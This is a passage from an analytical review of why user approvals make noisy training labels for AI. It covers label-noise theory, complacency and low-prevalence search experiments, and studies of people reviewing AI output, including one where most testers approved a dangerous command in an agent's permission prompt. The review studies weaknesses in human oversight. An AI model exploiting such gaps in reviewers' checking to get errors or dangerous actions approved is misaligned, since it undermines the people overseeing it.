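Their proof constructs two situations in which the correct answers differ but the labels are identical. For example, suppose that in the first situation two-thirds of a certain kind of output are right, and users' only error is to reject a quarter of the right ones. In the second, one-third are right, and users' only error is to approve a quarter of the wrong ones. Users approve half of the outputs in both situations. A good classifier should accept this kind of output in the first situation and reject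 it in the second, but the labels give no way to tell the situations apart.

Even if users' only mistakes are approving errors, different combinations of model accuracy and user checking can still produce the same approval rate. Users will approve 70% of a kind of output if 60% of it is right and they catch three-quarters of the errors, or if 40% of it is right and they catch half of the errors.

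Im and Grigas show that if the two label error rates (for right and for wrong outputs) can add up to at most ρ, then for any method there is a case in which its error rate is at least ρ/16 higher than the best classifier's. With ρ at 50%, that is about three extra mistakes per 100 outputs. They also show that ordinary training on the noisy labels keeps the extra error roughly proportional to ρ, so without true labels or further assumptions, more sophisticated methods can't improve on it by more than a constant factor.

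### Can an observer tell that a user misses failures?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an observer sees what a user chooses but not how well each choice turned out. The paper uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. In its version, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, which could be different AI tools. Each option succeeds with its own fixed probability, which the user has to learn from experience.

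The user chooses by Thompson sampling. For each option, she has a range of beliefs about how often it succeeds. Before every choice, she draws one guess at random from each range and picks the option with the highest guess. She therefore tries uncertain options at first and settles on the best one as her beliefs become more precise.

A biased user follows the same rule but misperceives some results. Biechy and colleagues first consider a static bias, in which the chance of misperceiving a result doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. Suppose she recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. A tool that works 60% of the time will then seem to work 80% of the time. Another user perceives every result correctly and has a tool that works 80% of the time. If each of their other tools also seems to work equally often for both users, and they start with the same beliefs,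 they will make each choice with the same probability.

Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds for any static bias of this kind and any number of choices. For every biased user, there is an unbiased user in a different environment whose choices look the same, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them. In their simulations, several classifiers tried to distinguish the two users from up to 800 choices, and all were right about 50% of the time. If the user recognises every success and a share *vd* of failures, a tool that works with probability *q* will seem to work with probability 1 − *vd*(1 − *q*), which is also the formula for the approval rate.

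Their other kind of bias depends on belief and is closer to the way people check less after a run of good results. The more the user expects an option to succeed, the less likely she is to recognise a failure. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user may settle on an inferior option and never leave it, because she grows so confident in it that she stops noticing its failures. The probability of this is above zero under fairly mild conditions on her starting beliefs about the other options. In one simulation of 1,000 choices, the biased user lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one, with losses measured against always picking the best option.

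An observer can expose this kind of bias by making one option fail several times in a row, whatever its real success rate. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a biased user who was confident in the first option hardly notices them and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the biased user starts out confident enough, a long enough run of forced failures will make the two users' next choices almost perfectly distinguishable.

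In a simulation, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types of user by 90%, where 0% means they behave identically and 100% means their behaviour is perfectly distinguishable. The theory guaranteed success within 260. A gentler method lets the user choose freely and makes the option fail only when she picks it. This took 27 rounds but imposed only about 10 failures on an unbiased user.

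Biechy and colleagues prove that forcing failures reveals nothing about a user whose static bias is to overlook successes but never failures. They leave open which interventions would expose the static bias of a user who misses a fixed share of errors and so takes failures for successes. They also leave open whether an observer could detect a belief-dependent bias without intervening.

The practical limits are more serious. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away. They call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes and say that safe tests need consent, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence. Their users are also simulated and fit the types the model assumes, whereas real people may stay with a tool out of habit or because they have good reasons to like it.

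In one respect, a developer with an approval log has an easier task than Biechy and colleagues' observer, who must infer what the user noticed from her later choices. The developer sees her verdict on each output. If the developer already knows that an output is wrong, her verdict is direct evidence about the catch rate.

### Which guarantees survive

Proven results about label noise differ by the kind of noise, so it matters which kind approvals produce. The table lists four standard models. In *Massart noise*, each example has its own probability of a wrong label, but that probability stays below a fixed limit of less than one-half.

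| Noise model | What it would mean for approvals | What a developer can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label is equally likely to be wrong, whether the output is right or wrong | The more accurate of two models still looks more accurate |
| Class-conditional | Users are equally likely to miss any error | Right outputs still get more approval, and a developer who knows the catch rate can correct the labels |
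| Massart | Some errors are easier to miss than others, but users catch each one more than half the time | With enough data, the most common label for each output is the true one |
| General instance-dependent | Users miss some errors more than half the time and others less | Nothing, without true labels or further assumptions |

Diochnos gives the exact relationship for random noise. If a share η of labels is wrong and a model's true error rate is *R*, its measured error rate is η + *R*(1 − 2η). With 2.8% of the labels flipped, a true error rate of 10% is measured as 12.2%, and a true error rate of 5% is measured as 7.5%, so the better model still has the lower measured rate. This ranking isn't guaranteed when users approve errors, because those approvals affect only wrong outputs.

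Menon and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for noise that varies from example to example. The best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if each example's chance of a wrong label is below one-half and doesn't depend on whether its true label is good or bad. Approvals meet the second condition if the request and the output together determine whether the output is right, because each output then has only one possible true label. This holds even though users in the worked examples never mislabel right outputs. The guarantee then requires only that users be more likely than not to catch each error.

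In the worked example, the early period meets that condition, with a catch rate of 72% for every error, but the later period doesn't, because the rate falls to 27%. The guarantee no longer holds, even though users have only become less likely to check and no error has become harder to find than any other. The class-conditional correction would still work, because it allows one of the two label error rates to exceed one-half. As Diochnos explains, the two rates need only add up to less than one, and in the later period they are 73% for wrong outputs and zero for right ones.

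Sometimes the log omits something that determines whether an output is right. The same code may be correct for one customer's database and wrong for another's. The guarantee for Massart noise then doesn't apply, even with fairly high catch rates, because users mislabel the code only where it is wrong.

Real approvals probably belong in the last row of the table, because some bugs are easier to see than others. Im and Grigas also cite a statistical test by other researchers that rejected the class-conditional model for real-world datasets. But the proofs for the last row cover the worst case, so they don't show that training on any particular product's approvals must fail. Training experiments can compare the noise types more directly.

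A developer could also use a separate catch rate for each kind of output, instead of one rate for everything or a different rate for each output. Diochnos describes a model based on the same idea, called constant-partition noise, which divides examples into a fixed number of groups, each with its own rate of label errors. In the example of the impossible tasks, users rejected 70 of the 100 admissions and 15 of the 100 plausible wrong answers. Dividing each number by its own catch rate, 70% and 15%, gives the correct count of 100 failures of each kind.

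The developer would have to measure those catch rates on outputs whose true labels it knows. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* proposes using a small set of expert-checked examples to estimate the errors in a large noisy set. The method relabels a noisy example only if the estimate differs from the cut-off by more than a safety margin. It either sends some of the doubtful examples to experts or gives them provisional labels. The margin is needed because an estimate from a small set will be inaccurate, and applying it to a large set could spread the inaccuracy to many labels.

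This difficulty grows as the assistant improves. If 5% of outputs are wrong, experts who review 200 of them will find about ten errors. If users catch 27% of errors, the developer's estimate of that rate from these ten errors will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Splitting the ten errors into several groups would make the estimate for each group less accurate.

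## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring reliable machines

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the machine fails, so it is easy to measure the share of failures that people catch. That share is hard to estimate from an approval log. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1980s, mostly with gauges, alarms and search pictures rather than text or code. They didn't train any models on people's responses, but if silence counts as approval, as it can in a chat product, each missed failure becomes a wrong label.

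### Four gauges in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while software monitored a set of gauges for them.

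An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment, with 24 participants, in more detail. In every ten-minute block there were 16 malfunctions, each of which moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from the middle. Usually a red light came on and the software fixed the fault in four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. After ten seconds the fault cleared anyway, so a participant who missed it saw no later sign of it.

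For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

The group with constant software and the group with alternating software did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. In each of the 11 blocks after that, the alternating group caught more failures. Its catch rate was above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still didn't catch up.

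Suppose a log had recorded an approval each time the software handled a malfunction, and each time it failed to and the person pressed no key. If the software handles 14 of 16 malfunctions and the person catches none of the failures, 2 of the 16 approvals are errors, or 12.5%. If the person catches 80% of the failures, the error rate among approvals falls to 2.8%. With the less reliable software, the corresponding rates are 44% and 13%.

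The experiment is better evidence that steady behaviour leads to inattention than that a good record does, though people often cite it as showing that reliable machines make us careless. Among people with constant software, those whose software missed seven of 16 malfunctions did not watch it reliably better than those whose software missed two. This fits poorly with the economic account, in which a machine that fails so often should get plenty of checks. Parasuraman and colleagues called the result somewhat surprising and hypothesised that people form a fixed view of a machine when they first meet it, and that unchanging behaviour reinforces the view. However, 24 people spread over four arrangements are too few to rule out a real difference between the two constant groups.

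The instructions also told both groups to focus on steering and fuel. This can't explain the gap between the groups, but it may have lowered the catch rate in both. People with the alternating software monitored better, and their steering and fuel management were no worse.

When Parasuraman and colleagues made watching the gauges the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability varied. This fits the view that complacency depends on competition for attention. It could also explain why an earlier air-traffic control simulation with a single monitoring task did not find that people were worse at detecting conflicts with a fallible computer aid than without one. If the same holds for AI output, approvals from people busy with other work will contain more errors than those from reviewers who have nothing else to do.

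One possible explanation for the original result is that the gauges were at the edge of the screen. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved them to the centre and tested 12 people who were not pilots. Six used software with a constant reliability of 87.5%, and six used software whose reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor in the constant group but not in the alternating group, so up to 12.5% of the constant group's approvals would again be errors. Six people per group are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the result suggests that putting output in front of someone, as a code editor does, isn't enough to make them check it.

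People can also miss many faults when a machine has not had a long run of successes. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally behaved oddly, for instance by letting the steering target drift. Participants later reported 50% of the oddities in steering, 40% of those in the gauges and 25% of those in fuel management. If these had been errors in a product's output, between half and three-quarters would have been counted as approved. However, the experimenters deliberately didn't ask about the oddities after every block, to discourage participants from looking for them.

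### A failure after a long success

Many people expect a good AI assistant to be much more reliable than software that misses two malfunctions in 16. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tested automation closer to that expectation. They had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two mistakes. It missed one target, an error that 34% of participants noticed, and reported one target that wasn't there, which 67% noticed.

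If silence counted as approval, about 48 of the 73 people would have labeled the overlooked target as good work, and about 24 would have labeled the false report that way. The bug that drops the last page of orders is more like the overlooked target, because the programmer has to notice that something is missing.

Sibley and colleagues also found that trust fell among people who noticed a failure and rose among people who didn't. Simulations of overreliance assume a loop of this kind, in which missed errors raise trust in the machine, and here it appeared in people's own ratings. But everyone in the experiment used the same near-perfect automation, so the results don't show how many more failures they would have caught with a less reliable system.

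In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of missing and wrong advice from a decision aid. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that gave correct advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave some participants no advice and others wrong advice. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

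Wrong advice also matters more for training labels than missing advice, because the log records a wrong answer as a success when the user follows it. When the assistant returns nothing, the user has no output to approve.

Another process-control experiment, with 24 participants, measured checking directly by recording how much information people looked up to verify the aid's recommendations. They looked up too little, and those who followed false advice tended to have checked least. Some people who checked too little still avoided the error, so checking too little made following false advice more likely but not inevitable.

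Participants in that experiment who had seen the aid fail a few times during training checked significantly more. This qualifies the finding of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that practice doesn't cure complacency. People who practice with a machine that works may learn to leave it alone unless they see failures that give them a reason to check. Still, the training did not eliminate the problem.

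In some tasks, people often accept the machine's errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) tested an aid called Caskade, which recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and following one counts as approval. People with these habits would approve about 678 correct recommendations and 57 wrong ones, so errors would make up 7.7% of the approvals, compared with 10% if everything were approved unchecked. They would also reject 222 correct recommendations and 43 wrong ones. The earlier worked examples mostly assumed that a rejection is reliable evidence of an error, but here only about one in six rejected recommendations would be wrong. A more transparent version of Caskade didn't reliably help. People followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations,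 compared with 51.3% for the standard version, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Rare targets, with no machine to trust

All of these experiments involve a machine that someone might trust too much. Visual search experiments can be run without one, so that the observer alone decides whether a picture contains a target. If people in such an experiment miss more targets when targets are rare, growing trust in a machine can't be the cause.

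In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare. If each target were an error and each answer of "no target" an approval, people would approve 35 errors in 1,000 pictures with 500 targets, and three in 1,000 pictures with ten targets. If the miss rate had stayed at 7%, they would have approved fewer than one of those ten.

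In this experiment, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose about fourfold, so the effect of rarity cancelled only part of the improvement. The number of approved errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If a developer's better model produces more approved errors than the old one, a rarity effect of this size can't be the whole explanation. Users must also be checking fewer outputs, or the remaining errors must be harder to see.

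The effect appears in specialists as well as in students looking for letters. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), specialists read the same breast cancer cases twice, once in clinical conditions where cancer was rare and once in a test set where it was common. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. If users missed errors in a model's output at the same rates, they would approve 30 of every 100 errors when errors were rare and 12 when they were common. A clinic differs from a test in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

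For some targets, people's tendency to miss rare items can undo almost all of the benefit of making errors rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If those rates applied to a kind of bug that occurs in slightly more than 100 of 10,000 outputs, users would approve about eight outputs containing it. If the developer then made the bug ten times rarer, users would still approve about seven.

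The psychologist Stephen Mitroff, who worked on the study, concluded that players adjust to how often each particular item appears, although the rare and common items in the game were different objects, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to see. He pointed out a similar pattern in mammograms. About one in 100 to 200 shows a cancer, but any given sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than that. If software users behave similarly, they will keep catching familiar kinds of bugs but miss unusual ones, even when bugs as a whole are fairly common.

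Caruso and colleagues pooled the available results and expect a new study to find a shift towards answering "no target" of between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations, a range from barely noticeable to very large. Shifts tended to be larger when the difference in target rarity was larger, but most experiments used target rates of 2–5%, and few went below 1%. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough data to include.

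### What people learn about their misses

In most search experiments, unlike in everyday work, people learn after each picture whether they were right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran the same letter search with and without this feedback, with targets in 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets became less common, and they gave up sooner on displays without a target. The 98 people who got no feedback showed no reliable change in either measure, but they raised more false alarms.

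Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and identifying cancer cells in blood. In both tasks, the rarity of targets shifted people's judgments only if they had feedback. A user who never learns which outputs were wrong may therefore be less prone to this effect than the classic experiments suggest.

A rate of 20% is not very rare, though, and other evidence suggests that people respond to rarity without feedback if they can learn about it some other way. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave 102 students a search task in which one display in ten contained a target, and never told them whether they were right on these displays. The students found more of these targets when the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that had both targets and feedback. A follow-up experiment indicated that the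 extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. A user could likewise form her expectations of an AI assistant from its reputation, or from not seeing errors that she would have noticed.

When experimenters let observers correct their previous answer, the observers often realised that they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key too quickly. Later experiments found that people still easily miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct their answers. The difference between hasty misses and persistent ones matters for a coding assistant, because a programmer who accepts a change in haste can undo it seconds later. If the log records only the click on "accept", it will contain a wrong label. Also recording whether the code is still there after 30 seconds may prevent that error.

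### Whether people miss the same things twice

In a simple letter search, the targets that people miss seem to have little in common. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people looking for a T among Ls miss 5–10% of targets, and cite an earlier result that missing a target once barely changes the chance of missing it again in the same display. If people missed AI errors in this way, the label noise would be close to class-conditional, and a second check would leave only 0.25–1% of the errors undetected.

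The pattern changes when some targets are harder to see than others. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. When both targets in a display were easy to see, people missed a target each time in 4.8% of displays, about the rate expected by chance. When one was easy and the other was hard, the figure was 17.8%. In 12.8% of these mixed displays they missed the same target both times, nearly twice the 6.8% expected by chance, and most of the excess came from the hard targets.

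The experiment shows that a mix of targets that are easy and hard to spot is enough to make misses partly systematic, even in a task this simple. Errors in code surely vary more in how easy they are to spot than letters on a screen do. The experiment tested the same person twice, so it doesn't establish that different people overlook the same targets.

### Trust and expertise

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*. They found that people who trusted the automation's performance more looked at the automated monitoring task less often. Trust in how the automation worked, or in its purpose, made no such difference.

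This is a correlation, and the causation could run in both directions, since someone who looks less will also see fewer failures. The link between trust and performance is less certain than the link between trust and looking. Griffiths and colleagues found that people took about ten seconds longer to respond after returning to manual control for each one-unit rise, on the study's scale, in their trust in highly automated equipment. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) tried to replicate this and found no effect of trust.

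Expertise offers only limited protection. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers in how strongly rarity affected them. Experience made more of a difference in a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), but didn't solve the problem. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

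| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a hospital used these ratings as labels to train the next version of the product, an inexperienced reader would give about ten wrong labels for the 12 misleading suggestions, and a very experienced one between six and seven. Combining ratings from readers with the same level of experience would not reliably fix this, because readers in every group rated fewer than half of these images correctly on average. Most readers in each group must therefore have been wrong on some images.

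The study compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, but everyone saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so it can't show how much those ten affected the results. The error rate of 12 in 40 is presumably far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. The suggestions were simulated, and each gave only a single category for an image. A radiologist could compare that category with the image at a glance, whereas someone checking a page of AI-written text or code first has to work out which parts could be wrong.

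## Experiments with people reviewing the output of modern AI

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission first, but a programmer who approves without reading could let it delete files or publish private data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people approve such commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, and the other 910 approved. Nothing dangerous ran, because the vendor had changed only the text.

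Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Out of 100 dangerous commands, they would approve about 83 early on, and the decline would add only about 12 more.

The decline in checking does more damage to what a developer can learn from the approvals. If testers approve every safe command, the gap in approval rates between safe and dangerous commands shrinks from 17 percentage points to 5. Under Natarajan and colleagues' bound, correcting the labels equally well would then take nearly 12 times as much data. The true gap may be even smaller, because testers may refuse some safe commands too. On the same assumption, testers late in a session refused only 5% of dangerous commands, while people in everyday use refuse about 3% of all permission prompts.

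### What else could explain the decline

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about. That probably made them less careful than programmers guarding their own files. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in real work, and it could be too high or too low.

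Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late catch rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random, or how many testers saw it after 50 prompts. If the position was not random, the late group may have included more hasty testers, because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. Suppose careful testers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always catch 5%. If four-fifths of the early group were careful and the whole late group was hasty, the catch rates would be 17% and 5%, even though no tester's checking had declined.

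Random positions would rule this out but leave two explanations. After 50 prompts, a tester may have come to trust the agent because she has seen a long run of harmless commands, or she may just be tired of the task. Separating the two would require a second group that answers the same number of prompts but occasionally sees an obviously bad command, much as Parasuraman and colleagues varied the reliability of their cockpit software.

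Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier replaces most manual approvals, would become the default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100%. This weakens the comparison between people and the classifier more than it weakens the finding that people missed most of the commands.

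### Better advice and less effort

Giving people AI of different quality tests more directly whether good AI makes them careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured mathematical skills, so every decision could be marked right or wrong.

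He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with AI recommendations that were 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, and told those with AI how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

Recruiters' effort varied as the economic account predicts. They had to click to open each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure how much they looked up. Recruiters with the 75% AI clicked more and spent more time per application than any other group, including those with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time, clicked less and followed the advice more often.

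The effect on accuracy is much less certain. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) calculated each group's accuracy from the paper's regression results.

| Recommendations | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters did better with the weaker AI, but only by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference was statistically significant only on a second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, and Collins notes that it was only just significant there. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Dell'Acqua's own institution, nevertheless calls the result clear and striking.

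He also points out that one group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did. The difference hardly matters to a developer, since real users also hear a product praised before they try it.

If the recruiters' decisions had become training labels, the labels would have been less accurate than the stronger AI's own recommendations. The recruiters were right 74.4% of the time and the AI 85%, so they must have overruled correct recommendations more often than wrong ones, by about 11 cases in every 100. Even if they had caught every AI mistake, only 37% of their rejections would have been justified. The recruiters therefore both trusted the AI too much and overruled it when it was right, as did the people who used the Caskade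 aid.

Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker AI but worse with the stronger and perfect ones. Dell'Acqua argues that this happened because they relied more on their own judgment, which helps only when the AI is often wrong. This fits the mammogram study, in which very experienced radiologists were the least swayed by the wrong suggestions.

### A month with a news chatbot

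People use AI products for months, much longer than a coding session lasts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed each item with a chatbot and judged it again. Then they judged new items alone.

Over the month, participants expressed agreement with the chatbot more often. By a keyword count, phrases such as "you're right" rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Participants did not question the chatbot less; questions to it went from 12.8% to 15.6%, a change small enough to be chance.

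Rani and colleagues also sorted the participants by comparing their written comments from the first and last sessions. About a fifth (14 of 67) had shifted from relying on themselves to accepting what the chatbot told them. Another 15 stayed self-reliant, and eight became more sceptical. These groups are loosely defined. One participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" appears as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

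The experiment can't show whether participants missed more of the chatbot's errors, because the chatbot made hardly any. Before the study began, Rani and colleagues removed the six of 55 news items that it got wrong. When participants had misjudged an item, they changed their minds in 81% of the conversations, which was the right choice with this chatbot. People who increasingly agree with an adviser that is consistently right may simply be learning how reliable it is.

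The study is more informative about how well people find errors when they look for them. Participants judged new items without help right after talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items that they judged to be real. If people lose this skill, they catch a smaller share of errors even when they check as often as before.

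Both tests behind this fall in accuracy came after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from the participants' accuracy before the study. On the items that participants judged before each conversation, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Part of the larger fall may therefore come from tiredness at the end of a session or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot. The study had no group without a chatbot, so participants might also have got worse anyway.

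### Reviewers whose answers become labels

Developers also pay annotators to label data. To save time, they often have a model suggest labels for the annotators to correct. If an annotator accepts a wrong suggestion, it goes straight into the training data.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, with 2,784 annotators. Each annotator saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The annotators believed the suggestions came from an AI, but Beck and colleagues had written them, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task.

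The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group, and four of the other seven were wrong. Annotators handled about two-thirds of those seven correctly. Averaged over the experiment's four kinds of error, they caught roughly two-thirds of the wrong suggestions, so about one in three was kept as a label.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the annotators to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These annotators rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click "incorrect". They let more wrong suggestions through but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the other group). The extra work made them more reluctant to reject anything. A programmer reviewing a code change is in a similar position, because if she rejects it she has to write the code herself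 or ask again.

Half of the annotators could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the other half. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so the result doesn't rule out that larger rewards would help. The annotators may also have already been trying as hard as they could.

Participants' opinions of AI mattered more. Some had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those who liked AI accepted more of the wrong suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics might explain it. If the pattern holds more widely, it makes user approval a less reliable signal of whether an output is correct, because people who choose to use an AI product presumably like AI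 more than average.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a labeling task that, like many, has no single right answer. Its 410 annotators assigned themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" to quotations from conversations about Covid vaccines. Five people labeled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the themes that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When annotators could see GPT-4's choices, the majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not make them noticeably less likely to accept the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions worked no faster than those without.

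The suggestions made one motive appear nearly five times as common. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw suggestions found 19.

Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues measured how well its labels matched the annotators' labels on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against annotators who worked unaided and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. A developer who tested the model against labels approved in this way would see a large but false improvement.

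The usual test of label quality, whether annotators agree with each other, would not reveal the problem either. All five annotators chose the same theme as GPT-4 in 8% of cases when they worked unaided, and in 38% when the screen had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. When reviewers have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

Expertise may not prevent this. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators agreed with a language model on 43.9% of labels when they worked alone and on 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

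Because these tasks are subjective, the higher agreement doesn't prove that the annotators accepted errors. Some suggestions may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labeling project, describes cases where a model found labels that people had missed. However, its annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own.

### A falling catch rate or a low one

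These experiments leave little doubt that people accept a lot of wrong or questionable AI output. They provide much less evidence that people accept more of it after the AI has often been right, which is the first step in the argument about declining checks. Schroeder and colleagues and *The LLM Effect* compared people who saw suggestions with people who didn't, so their results can't show whether anyone's checking declined. Of the experiments described here, only Anthropic's found a lower catch rate later on, and that may be because the testers who saw the command late differed from those who saw it early.

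Beck and colleagues tested the effect of a track record directly by making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. The two groups caught errors at about the same rate, although the track record should have made a considerable difference to how closely they checked the next seven suggestions. For someone who starts with a uniform prior, three right answers reduce the expected error rate to 20%, while three wrong ones raise it to 80%.

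This is evidence against a quick effect of good or bad first impressions, but we can't infer much from it about long-term use, since three suggestions are far fewer than 50 permission prompts. Some annotators may also not have realised whether the first suggestions were right, and so had no track record to learn from. Others may have examined each table afresh or already had a firm opinion of AI.

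Annotators sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 seconds on the others. People usually get faster as they learn a task, so they may not have been checking less carefully. A falling catch rate over the last seven tables would have been stronger evidence of less careful checking, but the software did not record the order in which each annotator saw them.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also spent less time per application in the second half of the task, whichever AI they had, but their accuracy hardly changed. He suggests that they became more tired but also more efficient. Time spent is therefore an unreliable measure of checking, and a developer who sees users approving output faster cannot conclude that they are missing more errors.

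In Anthropic's experiment, even among testers who saw the dangerous command early, most approved it. If users catch few errors from the start, a developer can't assume that a new user's approvals are reliable and that only those from later months are suspect.

### Errors that look right

The argument's second claim is that people miss different kinds of errors from the ones they catch. Beck and colleagues' results support this, because the catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Annotators caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, which they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught about 77% of figures that appeared in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. When they had to apply the rules for which figures count, they caught only 31% of the errors.

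If a model made 100 errors with digits and 100 with rules, reviewers would approve 18 of the digit errors and 69 of the rule errors at these rates. Rule errors would make up half of the model's mistakes but nearly four-fifths of the mistakes in the approved data. A developer who compared the rejected suggestions with the approved ones would probably conclude that the model's main weakness was copying numbers.

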